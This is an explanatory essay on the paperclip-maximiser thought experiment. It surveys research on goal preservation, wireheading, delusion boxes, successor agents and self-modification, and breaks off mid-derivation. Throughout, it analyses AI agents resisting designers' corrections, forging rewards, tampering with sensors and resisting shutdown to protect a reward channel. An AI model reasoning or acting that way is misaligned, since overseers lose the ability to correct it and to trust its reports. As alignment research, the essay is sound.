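# Would a rational AI avoid traps that exploit its goals? The paperclip maximiser as a test case

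## The paperclip maximiser and the traps it might face

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Since 2003, philosophers and AI researchers have used it to think about what a very capable machine would do with a goal that no human shares, focusing mostly on how it would affect the rest of the world. Others might also be able to exploit the machine, because its only goal is known to everyone. A trap is a situation that uses an agent's goal to produce a result that is bad by the standard of that goal, or contrary to what its designers intended.

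Suppose a paperclip maximiser runs a factory where a counter counts its paperclips. A stranger offers it a switch that would make the counter read infinity. Would the maximiser press the switch?

Someone who thinks the machine pursues high numbers will say yes, since no number is higher, while someone who takes its name literally will say no, since a counter is not a paperclip. They have different machines in mind, and describing the difference precisely requires a few terms.

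### What the machine wants and how it chooses

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a reference site about AI, defines the machine's utility as linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Ten paperclips that last a year are therefore worth the same as one that lasts ten years, and the millionth paperclip adds as much as the first. The function includes nothing else, not even the paperclip counter.

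The machine rarely knows for certain what an action will bring, so it also needs a way to compare gambles. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is an act and *s* is a state of the world, a way things might be that the act does not determine. P(s) is the probability the agent assigns to *s*, and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of doing *a* in *s*. The agent multiplies the two for each state and adds the results.

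In the switch example, every paperclip lasts equally long, so utility is just the number of paperclips. Pressing the switch means stopping the line for an hour, which loses 1,000 paperclips. The machine considers two states. In the first, which it thinks 99% likely, the switch only alters the counter. In the second, which it thinks 1% likely, the stranger has also wired the switch to a second factory that will make 50,000 paperclips.

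EU(press) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 500

EU(decline) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 1,000

The machine declines to press, and its calculation ignores the infinity on the counter. If its utility function were the counter's reading, pressing would beat every alternative. Researchers call this wireheading, which means raising the score directly instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. The stranger could still get the machine to press by persuading it that the second factory has a better than 2% chance of existing. If he was lying, the machine would lose 1,000 paperclips even though its goal was unchanged and its arithmetic was correct.

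On Arbital's account, the core premise of a paperclip maximiser is only that, once it has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. It need not calculate perfectly, so it may overlook some options and misjudge others.

Whether a rational AI would avoid such traps depends on what "rational" means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can have that skill whatever its goals are. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares in the ordinary way about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom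 takes no side, because the man might still plan flawlessly for what he does care about.

The paperclip maximiser is in the same position. If it is irrational to want endless paperclips, then the machine was irrational before the stranger arrived, and how it handles the switch hardly matters. The question about traps arises only if "rational" means good at choosing means to a goal, so this report uses the word in that sense.

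An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), separates the two with a thought experiment. In MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), he imagines a being from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it manufactures. People would get very good at making paperclips. They would research better methods and remember to keep growing food so that they could go on making them. Yudkowsky claims that a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective as these people, with no defect in its intelligence. This is a case of what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with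 almost any final goal.

People who are paid per paperclip have a motive to give their patron a false count if they think it will be believed. A machine that wants the paperclips themselves gains nothing from a false count unless it helps the machine get more steel. Yudkowsky does not dwell on this difference.

Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources, because those means help with almost any goal. A paperclip maximiser would make no paperclips if it were dismantled and fewer if it were robbed. Bostrom expects such agents to value many kinds of information for the same reason. If he is right, the maximiser has a general motive to avoid traps even though nobody designed it to be cautious. But he claims this for a wide range of goals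 and situations, not all of them, so each kind of trap must be considered separately.

### Where the thought experiment came from

The paperclip maximiser reached print in a short conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which lists ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, might differ from people. One is that its motives need not be humanlike. It might be content to serve humanity, or it might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Resistance to changing its goal was therefore part of the original example. Bostrom later imagines a well-meaning team of programmers making a big mistake in designing the goal system, after which the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing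 portions of space into paperclip factories.

He presents this as a possibility rather than a prediction, using the phrases "perfectly possible" and "could result", and he describes the whole paper as a cartoonish sketch. He also concludes that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, which he would be unlikely to advise if he expected a paperclip maximiser.

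Yudkowsky also has a claim to the idea. On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, about hostile AIs that were only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". The conference where Bostrom presented his paper opened in Baden-Baden on 28 July that year, but he may have written the paper before Yudkowsky's message. The paper cites Yudkowsky on two other matters and credits nobody for the paperclips. When Harris asked him in 2018, Yudkowsky said that the idea was his as far as he knew, but that it could still be Bostrom's. The entry on the community wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, then Yudkowsky's mailing-list message.

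They disagree more over what the example is for. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had been answering people who thought that whatever minds smarter than ours created would be worthwhile, so nobody should stand in their way. He feared an AI with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He dislikes the popular retelling, in which somebody puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and it takes over the universe. He says the first general AI will come from a research laboratory, and the people there are not foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He worries that designers will aim at one goal and get another by accident, because it is technically hard to give an AI a particular goal and make it keep that goal. Paperclips stand for any such accidental goal that is worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective".

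The editors of LessWrong's wiki changed the name to stop the factory story from spreading, or at least to distance themselves from it. The historical note in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* distinguishes two kinds of failure. In an outer alignment failure, people give the AI the wrong goal. In an inner alignment failure, they give it some other goal, but its internal processes converge on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. According to the note, Yudkowsky said he had meant the inner kind all along. His March 2003 sentence doesn't specify how the AI got its goal, so this reading depends on his later statement.

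Whether the designers intended the machine's goal affects who loses when it falls into a trap. If they wanted paperclips and built the machine to pursue them, a stranger who cheats it out of paperclips also cheats the designers. If the goal arose by accident in training, it already differs from what the designers want before the stranger arrives, and it might be about the paperclip counter rather than paperclips.

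### Why paperclips make a good test

According to LessWrong, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, and because paperclips seem to pose little danger and stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. They also have other advantages for studying traps.

Paperclips are countable, so the loss from a trap can be stated as a number, as with the switch. The goal is also unlimited. A person who has enough money can dismiss a dubious investment, but the maximiser never has enough paperclips and must weigh every offer. Capping the goal would help less than one might think. A footnote in Bostrom's 2012 paper describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that it had made 32 and that they met the specifications, and it could keep checking for as long as no other action had a higher expected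 utility. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but never quite nothing. Such an agent seems hard to fool about its count but easy to keep busy with more checks.

When somebody turns down a drug that would make them feel successful while their life fell apart, we explain the refusal by their pride, their honesty or their children. The maximiser has no such motives and cares only about paperclips. If it refuses the stranger's switch, we have to explain the refusal in terms of paperclips and probabilities, and we cannot appeal to the idea that a sensible agent would see how hollow the prize was.

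Finally, paperclips are easy to fake. Someone setting a trap could give the machine a false count, hold a picture of paperclips up to its camera, make bent wires too small to hold paper, or change the dictionary definition of the word. Most of the traps depend on a similar gap between the machine's goal and the evidence it uses to judge whether it has achieved that goal.

All this makes the maximiser a clean specimen. Whether any real agent resembles it is a separate dispute.

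### Three questions to put to every trap

1. Is the result bad by the agent's own goal, or only by its designers' intention?
2. Does the agent have a reason to avoid it?
3. Can the agent recognise it?

When people ask whether a smart machine would "fall for" something, they often confuse failure by its designers' standards with failure by its own goal. A maximiser that strips the Earth for steel is a catastrophe for its designers, but it succeeds by its own goal. It therefore has no reason to avoid doing this, and more intelligence would only make it go faster. The same is true of the switch if training happened to leave the machine caring about the counter. Its designers would call the switch a trap, but pressing it would serve the machine's goal.

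Avoiding a result that is bad by the agent's own standards may take more effort than it is worth. Bostrom gives an example in the 2012 paper. If an agent's beliefs break the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favourable to it but together guarantee it a loss. Bostrom argues that not every intelligent agent would correct its beliefs for this reason. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

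Bostrom holds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to see the true instrumental reasons for its actions, which should help the machine recognise traps. But he also wrote in his 2003 paper that artificial minds might easily guard against some human errors while running a greater risk of others "that not even the most hapless human would make". In the worked example, the outcome depended on whether the machine put the chance of a second factory at one per cent or three. A better reasoner will be harder to push from one figure to the other, but it still has to rely on the evidence it has, and the stranger may control some of that evidence.

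The traps themselves come in six kinds:

- Someone offers to change the machine's goal, so that it will want something other than paperclips, perhaps something much easier to get.
- A counterfeit or a tampered sensor makes it look as if more paperclips exist than really do, as the stranger's switch would.
- The machine meets objects that might or might not count as paperclips, and its goal as written does not settle the matter.
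- A trader leads it through a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the machine, that together leave it certainly worse off.
- A stranger promises so vast a number of paperclips that even a tiny chance of getting them outweighs a sure cost, a ploy that philosophers call Pascal's mugging.
- A blackmailer threatens to destroy paperclips, or to prevent their manufacture, unless the machine does what he wants.

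## Offers to change its goal

The stranger offers to change the machine's utility function so that it values staples instead of paperclips. If the machine refuses, it will make another 1,000,000 paperclips. If it accepts, it will make 10 more paperclips before the change takes effect and then a billion staples, because staples are easier to make. He points out that the changed machine would value its staples and never regret the decision.

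Most researchers who have written about offers to change a machine's goal think a rational machine would refuse. It has to decide before the change, so it judges the offer by its current goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, a billion staples are worth nothing to it.

### Judging the offer by the present goal

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Such a system can rewrite its own software, and it evaluates a rewrite as it does any other action, by predicting the consequences. These are large, because a rewrite affects everything the system does afterwards. The system would strongly favour some rewrites, such as a faster algorithm, which would help for the rest of its existence. But if a rewrite replaced its goal, its later versions would work just as hard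 for something else. The system judges that future by its present utility function, the only one it has when it chooses, so it gives the future a low score and declines the rewrite. Omohundro condensed the argument to "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility" in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper.

He also describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. This is worse than the staples example, because the changed agent would work against its old goal rather than just neglect it.

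Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the passage in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014). Gandhi does not want to kill anyone, so he refuses the pill if he correctly predicts that it would make him more likely to do so. He might be delighted with the pill after taking it, but he makes the choice according to what he wants now. Yudkowsky takes the example to support a "folk theorem" that rational agents, under ordinary circumstances, modify themselves only in ways that preserve their utility functions. Gandhi might also refuse out of conscience, but the paperclip maximiser would refuse only because of what it predicts the change would do.

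"Ordinary circumstances" allows for exceptions, and Omohundro lists some. A machine's goal might refer to its own utility function. For example, it might want the stored function to have the value zero, which it could best achieve by changing the function. A machine with a very large utility function might delete parts it never expected to use to free memory. Or it might adopt a taste for revenge as a bargaining move, to deter its enemies. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he adds that a system that has become very poor might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might accept a change that kept some of its original goals if the alternative was destruction.

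In all these cases, adopting the new goal is the better choice by the standard of the old one. The maximiser would therefore give up its goal in exchange for enough paperclips, and anyone can work out how many. If the stranger offered 999,991 ready-made paperclips along with the rewrite, accepting would lead to 1,000,001 paperclips and refusing to 1,000,000. The maximiser would agree to want staples instead, and by its present goal it would be right to do so, as long as the stranger delivered the paperclips.

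### Three ways to value the future

Omohundro assumes that the machine scores the future with its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens when an agent scores it some other way. At each time step in their model, the agent acts on the world and also selects its utility function for the next step, which may be the one it already has. It can make any change to itself at any time. This overstates what a real machine could do, but if an agent with this much freedom leaves its goal alone, a more limited one should too.

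The agent chooses an action by adding up the utility it expects at every later step. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that calculate this sum differently. They call an agent's rule for choosing actions its policy.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores every step with its present utility function, but it predicts its later actions as if it would keep following its present policy, whatever changes it makes to itself.
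- A *realistic* agent scores every step with its present utility function and predicts the actions that its changed self would really take.

In symbols, if the present step is *t*, the three agents maximise these quantities:

Hedonistic: E_same [ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]

Ignorant: E_same [ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) ]

Realistic: E_actual [ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) ]

The sum runs over every step *k* from the present onwards, and hₖ is everything that has happened up to step *k*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. E_same averages over the futures the agent would expect if its present policy kept making the decisions, and E_actual averages over those it would expect if each later version of the agent decided for itself. The hedonistic formula uses uₖ₊₁, a utility function the agent has yet to acquire, while the other two use uₜ, its current one.

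The stranger's offer shows how the three differ. Suppose the changed machine would value each staple as much as the present machine values a paperclip, with no discounting.

| Agent | What it expects if it accepts | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 paperclips and a billion staples | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 1,000,000 paperclips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Indifferent |
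| Realistic | 10 paperclips and a billion staples | 10 | 1,000,000 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent predicts the future correctly and still accepts the offer, because it judges the future staples by the goal it will have when they exist. It would accept any goal that promised a higher score. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best policy is to adopt a utility function that gives every possible outcome the maximum value, so a stranger could offer it that function instead of a goal of making staples. Their example is a chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function by typing a command. It sets the function to return 1 whatever happens, and then only needs to make sure that nobody changes it back.

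The ignorant agent has the right goal but thinks it will go on making paperclips even after the rewrite. It therefore sees no difference between the two options and might choose by tossing a coin. If it accepts, it gets 10 paperclips instead of the million it expected. Everitt and colleagues say that designers typically produce such an agent when they treat it as separate from the world it acts on and unaffected by its own actions.

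Only the realistic agent refuses as Omohundro predicted. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its initial policy is optimal, every later policy it actually adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. It may still modify itself, for instance to compute faster, but none of the changes will make the outcome worse by its original goal. Hibbard had already shown, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so will not change its utility function. The newer theorem also covers an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

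Greater intelligence would correct the ignorant agent's mistake, but it would not help the hedonistic agent, which has made no mistake about the facts and would only find the bug sooner. The paperclip maximiser is realistic almost by definition, because its count of future paperclips has to allow for the ones its later selves will fail to make. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological". Their result is more informative about what designers might build by accident. They warn that an agent that optimises its utility separately at every step, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to change its goal.

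A realistic agent's resistance to changes in its goal both helps and hinders its designers. If they gave it the wrong utility function and want to correct the error, it will resist them for the same reason that it resists the stranger, because the correction is a trap when judged by its current goal. Bostrom's original paperclip maximiser also resisted correction.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

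Some philosophers doubt that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, point out that instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has. Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all through the first day without pressing it. On the second day she leaves the wall half finished, but by then she no longer wants it blue. If she never neglects the means to an end she has at the time, she is never instrumentally irrational.

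In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic argued that the failure in this example happens on the first day. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows there won't be one unless she presses it, so pressing it is a necessary means to an end she has. Southan replied that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that he was not predicting what any agent would do. He claims only that an agent that abandons its goal violates no requirement of instrumental rationality, because the goal will go unachieved only after the agent no longer has it.

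The critic seems to be right about any agent that cares how the future turns out. The paperclip maximiser wants there to be paperclips, whether or not it will still want them when they are made, so it has a reason to press the button. Southan and his co-authors have a better case against the claim that almost every rational agent would press it. An agent might care about its goal only for as long as it has it, and the idea of choosing good means doesn't rule out such an agent. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supports a more modest version of the usual view, having found in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving one's desires even if those desires are selected at random.

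### Mistakes about what a change will do

Yampolskiy objects that a real agent who finds a pill would not know what it does, as Gandhi did. It could analyse the chemistry and try to predict the effects on its body, but a perfect analysis is next to impossible. Even an agent that judged the consequences of modifying itself with 99% accuracy, which he considers superhuman, would get one decision in a hundred wrong. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, he concludes that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

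If each modification independently has a 99% chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that the goal survives 100 of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The arithmetic is correct, but it should count only decisions about modifying the machine, and hardly any of the trillions of decisions would be of that kind. Choosing which coil of steel to feed into the line, for example, doesn't put the machine's goal at risk. The machine can also refuse a modification without working out what it would do, just as Gandhi can leave an unlabelled pill on the table and stay as he is. Some of its errors will be refusals of harmless upgrades, which leave it slower than it could have been but don't change its goal. It can also test a change on a copy before adopting it.

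A paperclip maximiser that refused every change to itself would be safe from offers that replace its goal, but it would also give up improvements that would let it make more paperclips. Suppose that each upgrade raises the machine's lifetime output by 2% and carries a 1% risk of replacing its goal, after which it makes no paperclips. Accepting one upgrade multiplies its expected output by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, so it accepts. The same reasoning applies to each later upgrade. After 100 upgrades, a machine that began with an expected output of 1,000,000 paperclips has a 37% chance of making about 7.2 million and a 63% chance of making none. Its expected output is now about 2.65 million, so by its own standard the machine was right to accept every upgrade, even though it will probably lose its goal along the way.

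Better judgement delays the loss of the machine's goal. If the machine judges each modification with 99.99% accuracy, its goal has a 99% chance of surviving 100 modifications, but only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000. To keep its goal indefinitely, the machine would have to stop modifying itself at some point or make its errors increasingly rare.

Whether small errors stay small depends partly on what kind they are. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) applied Everitt and colleagues' model of perfect agents to imperfect ones. They found that if an agent has a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong model of its environment or the wrong discount rate, being able to modify itself does not increase its worst possible loss. Such an agent still chooses the action it judges best, so it avoids changes it judges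 harmful. But an agent that sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one it knows of can deteriorate exponentially.

This happens because of discounting. Suppose that the agent can gain at most 1 unit of utility per step, discounts each step by a factor of 0.9 and tolerates choices that fall short of the best by up to 0.01. A loss of one whole unit 44 steps from now is worth slightly less than 0.01 today, so the agent may let through a modification that will cause it. In general, the worst-case loss measured at step *t* is

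ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

where ε is the size of the error the agent tolerates. With these numbers the bound reaches its maximum of 10 units, which is everything the agent could still gain, at the 67th step. If the agent always chose the best action but had a utility function that was wrong by up to 0.01, it could never lose more than 0.2.

Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that not every such agent would do so badly. They also leave out any human who might notice the drift and correct it. The paperclip maximiser may be less exposed than their agents because, on Arbital's definition, it does not discount the future, so it would not treat a loss as small just because it comes late.

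It is less clear how to classify Yampolskiy's unlabelled pill. The agents in this model may be wrong about the world, but they know what each modification will do to them. A machine that misjudges what an upgrade will do will choose a worse option than the best one available, which looks more like the dangerous kind of error. Everitt and colleagues had already named the agents' knowledge of their own modifications as the next assumption to relax.

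### Building a successor

A machine can lose its goal without altering its own code if it builds a more capable machine that takes over the work and has a different goal. Omohundro thought a system might similarly build proxy agents to run its improved code if its designers tried to stop it from rewriting itself. A successor that makes staples would be as bad for paperclip production as the stranger's rewrite.

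In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) argued that a paperclip AI would see this danger and hold back. He models an economy without property rights, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. Whoever switches on an AI faces a control problem if the AI has different interests, is stronger than its creator, and wants more resources than its creator and everyone weaker hold. A paperclip AI switched on by people could meet all three conditions, as Bostrom feared.

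Gans then makes two assumptions about self-improvement. An AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. A paperclip AI begins with no power. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, that AI will be stronger and will use every resource to become stronger still, so the number of paperclips falls to zero. The paperclip AI therefore refrains, because it can then make at least some. It can safely switch on an AI that researches better ways to make paperclips, because that AI has no power either and would refuse to create a power-seeker for the same reason. Gans wrote in a later column, *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), "Our control problem is the AI's control problem too." If he is right, the paperclip AI would have to get its steel by trade, and its human owners could keep control of it.

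Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could get around this by giving its offspring the goal of collecting resources for its parent. The offspring could never be certain that its parent no longer needed it, and it might not be able to undo switching itself off. It would therefore keep running and gathering power, using resources that could have become paperclips. Gans is more worried about an AI that could improve itself without handing over to a separate agent and could bind its future self to its original goal. He leaves open whether that is possible, and grants that if it is, the danger to people returns.

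LessWrong commenters on the column thought that the machine had two advantages over people. It already has code that describes its goal, and copying that code into a successor should be much easier than turning human values into code. The machine also does not need to be confident of success. Gans's comparison of some paperclips with none assumes that the successor is certain to want something else. Suppose that the machine could make a million paperclips by itself and that a faithful successor would make a trillion. Because the machine's utility is linear in paperclips, building the successor is the better bet whenever the chance of getting its goal right exceeds one in a million. People in a similar position have a reason to wait, since others roughly share their values and might solve the problem for them, but nobody else will build a paperclip maximiser for the machine.

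Another reader replied to the point about copying that having code doesn't mean having "code that's in an unpluggable and reusable module". The machine could pass on its utility function unchanged if programmers had written it as a separate file. But if the goal emerged from training and is spread through the whole system, the machine might be no better at extracting it than its designers were.

That would make the successor less likely to have paperclips as its goal, but it would not restore the self-restraint that Gans hoped for. A machine that valued each additional paperclip less than the one before might well decline such a gamble, but a linear maximiser would accept it even with a very small chance of success. It could build the successor while fully expecting to fail, and the most likely result would be a powerful machine with a different goal. The reader who proposed the gamble suggested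 that this machine would look like a staple maximiser.

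## Counterfeit paperclips and tampered sensors

A forgery gives the machine false evidence that it has achieved its goal, without changing the goal. Someone else may forge the evidence, or the machine may do it itself if false evidence is easier to produce than paperclips. Whether the machine would do this depends on what its utility function refers to.

Suppose a camera looks down on the bin where finished paperclips land. A program counts the paperclips in each image and sends the count to the machine as its reward, a number meant to signal success. The machine has one day and three options. It can run the production line, tape a photograph of a million paperclips over the lens, or break into the counting program and set the reward to a billion.

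| Action | Paperclips made | Paperclips in the image | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the line | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rewrite the counting program | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |

A machine whose utility is its reward rewrites the program that computes the reward. One whose utility is the number of paperclips in the camera image tapes up a photograph of paperclips, while one whose utility is the number of paperclips in the world runs the production line. All three predict the same results and reason equally well about means, so more intelligence would not make them choose the same action.

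The machine that wants real paperclips has no direct access to the world either. It scores each action by how many paperclips its model of the world predicts the action will produce, and that model includes the camera, the tape and the photograph. The model predicts that taping the photograph over the camera would make later images show a million paperclips but produce none, so the plan scores zero.

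### When the counterfeit is success

A reward-maximiser values a forged reward of a billion as much as an earned one, so only its designers would call the forgery a trap. The same is true of the stranger's switch when the machine cares about the counter. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, while a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can make its sensors report the maximum reward.

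This settles many disputes about whether a clever AI would wirehead, because the two sides are often talking about different machines. Yampolskiy describes a consensus that sufficiently advanced machines will choose not to wirehead, but observes that simple reinforcement learners do. Both can be true if the advanced machines have goals about the world and the simple ones only have a reward signal. Everitt and Hutter make the same distinction with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user the most pleasant delusions but makes him useless to the real world. A reward-maximiser would enter the machine, but an agent that cared about the state of the world would not.

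### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out what several kinds of agent would do if they could control their own senses. In the model, an inner environment produces observations, which pass through a delusion box before they reach the agent. At every step, the agent acts on the inner environment and gives the box a program to run. The box starts by passing everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything. The agents are idealised learners that weigh every computable environment consistent with their experience, which no real computer could do.

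The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and maximises its total over a fixed number of future steps. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the full reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

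P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, being two-thirds sure that the box works is enough for the agent to choose it. If honest work earns 0.9, being 91% sure is enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 once, when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It judges from its observations alone whether it has reached the goal, so it programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that would count as success. If it needs three steps to fake success and ten to achieve it, the fake is worth 128 (2⁷) times as much, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists.

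The *prediction-seeking agent* scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to show something monotonous and predicts that.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It looks for observations it cannot predict, and it would learn nothing about the inner environment from a display it had programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue that the best version of this agent will not use the box consistently, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They recommend the knowledge-seeking design as the most suitable for a general AI because it is the only one of the four that behaves as intended. It would suit a paperclip factory poorly, though, because it would run the production line only while it could learn something from doing so.

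None of these agents is a paperclip maximiser. The closest is the goal-seeker, whose goal could be to make a thousand paperclips, but any observations that looked like a thousand paperclips would satisfy its utility function.

### A machine that only wants to survive

Ring and Orseau found that a machine that has forged its reward can still be dangerous, even though it has everything it wants. They let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. They compared the reinforcement-learning agent with a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

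The argument uses a simple case in which the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The box can change the reward while letting other information through, so the agent can forge its reward and still observe the world. The best reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1 at every step while its program is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton takes over. The reward always equals the survival agent's utility, so the two agents have the same best policy.

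Ring and Orseau prove this equivalence only for agents that already know their environment and under these special conditions. They think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from learning agents in the real world. They call their results "statements" rather than theorems and support them with "arguments", though they give proofs where they can.

A machine like this would be worse for the factory's designers than an idle one. It would make no paperclips but would still see and plan, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing the counting program. Yampolskiy's list of dangers includes a machine that kills people to protect its reward channel, and one that turns the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. The second danger requires a reward with no upper limit, but Ring and Orseau's reward has a maximum of 1.

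The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice. They can generally fool themselves only by replacing their observations, which blinds them to threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first find safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then switch on the box. The prediction-seeker needs information to stay alive, but new information makes its predictions worse.

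An agent that wants to survive can also be trapped through that goal. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually stops trying the action, so it will not find out if the action later becomes safe. A stranger who could stage a few such deletions could stop the agent from taking actions that would have benefited it.

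### Why a machine that wants paperclips would refuse

The best-known argument that a machine would not fake its own success comes from Omohundro. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro imagines a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it will win. The machine keeps a counter of its wins in memory and could increase it directly. To evaluate this option, it predicts what a version of itself that did this would do. That version would spend its time raising the counter instead of playing chess and would win fewer games, so the machine rejects the change. Omohundro expects it to work hard to prevent such a change, because becoming a wirehead would be very harmful to its goal.

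The argument holds only if the machine's internal model represents "games of chess" and "winning" correctly. It also fails, as Omohundro warned in his 2008 talk, if the designers tell the machine to maximise the number in its register of wins.

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) reached a similar conclusion about agents whose utility depends on what they observe. The machine that taped a photograph over the lens wanted only paperclips in the image, whereas Dewey's utility function takes in the whole history of the agent's interactions with the world. If an agent with this function tapes up a photograph, the tampering leaves evidence in the history, and a well-designed function will give no credit for the images that follow. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker used the box because its utility function depended on its observations but not on its actions, including programming the box.

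Dewey argues that his agent would not falsify its memories to fool its future self either, for the same reason that it would refuse a new goal. His argument makes the function hard to write, because the function must allow for the reliability of every sensor. The argument also covers only tampering by the agent itself. If a stranger tapes up the photograph overnight, the agent's history may contain no trace of it.

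Hibbard instead proposed model-based utility functions. The agent uses its experience to build a model of the environment, and its utility depends on what the model contains, such as the number of paperclips in the bin. Changing an image doesn't change that number. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he compares this with his reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that the drug would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now. He concedes, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, that such a utility function has no simple mathematical expression.

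Hibbard's original paper gave examples of agents that refuse to delude themselves. Everitt and Hutter supply a short general proof, which also reveals a condition that is easy to miss. They divide the state of the world into the state of the agent's sensors and everything else, which they call the inner state. If utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action *a* is

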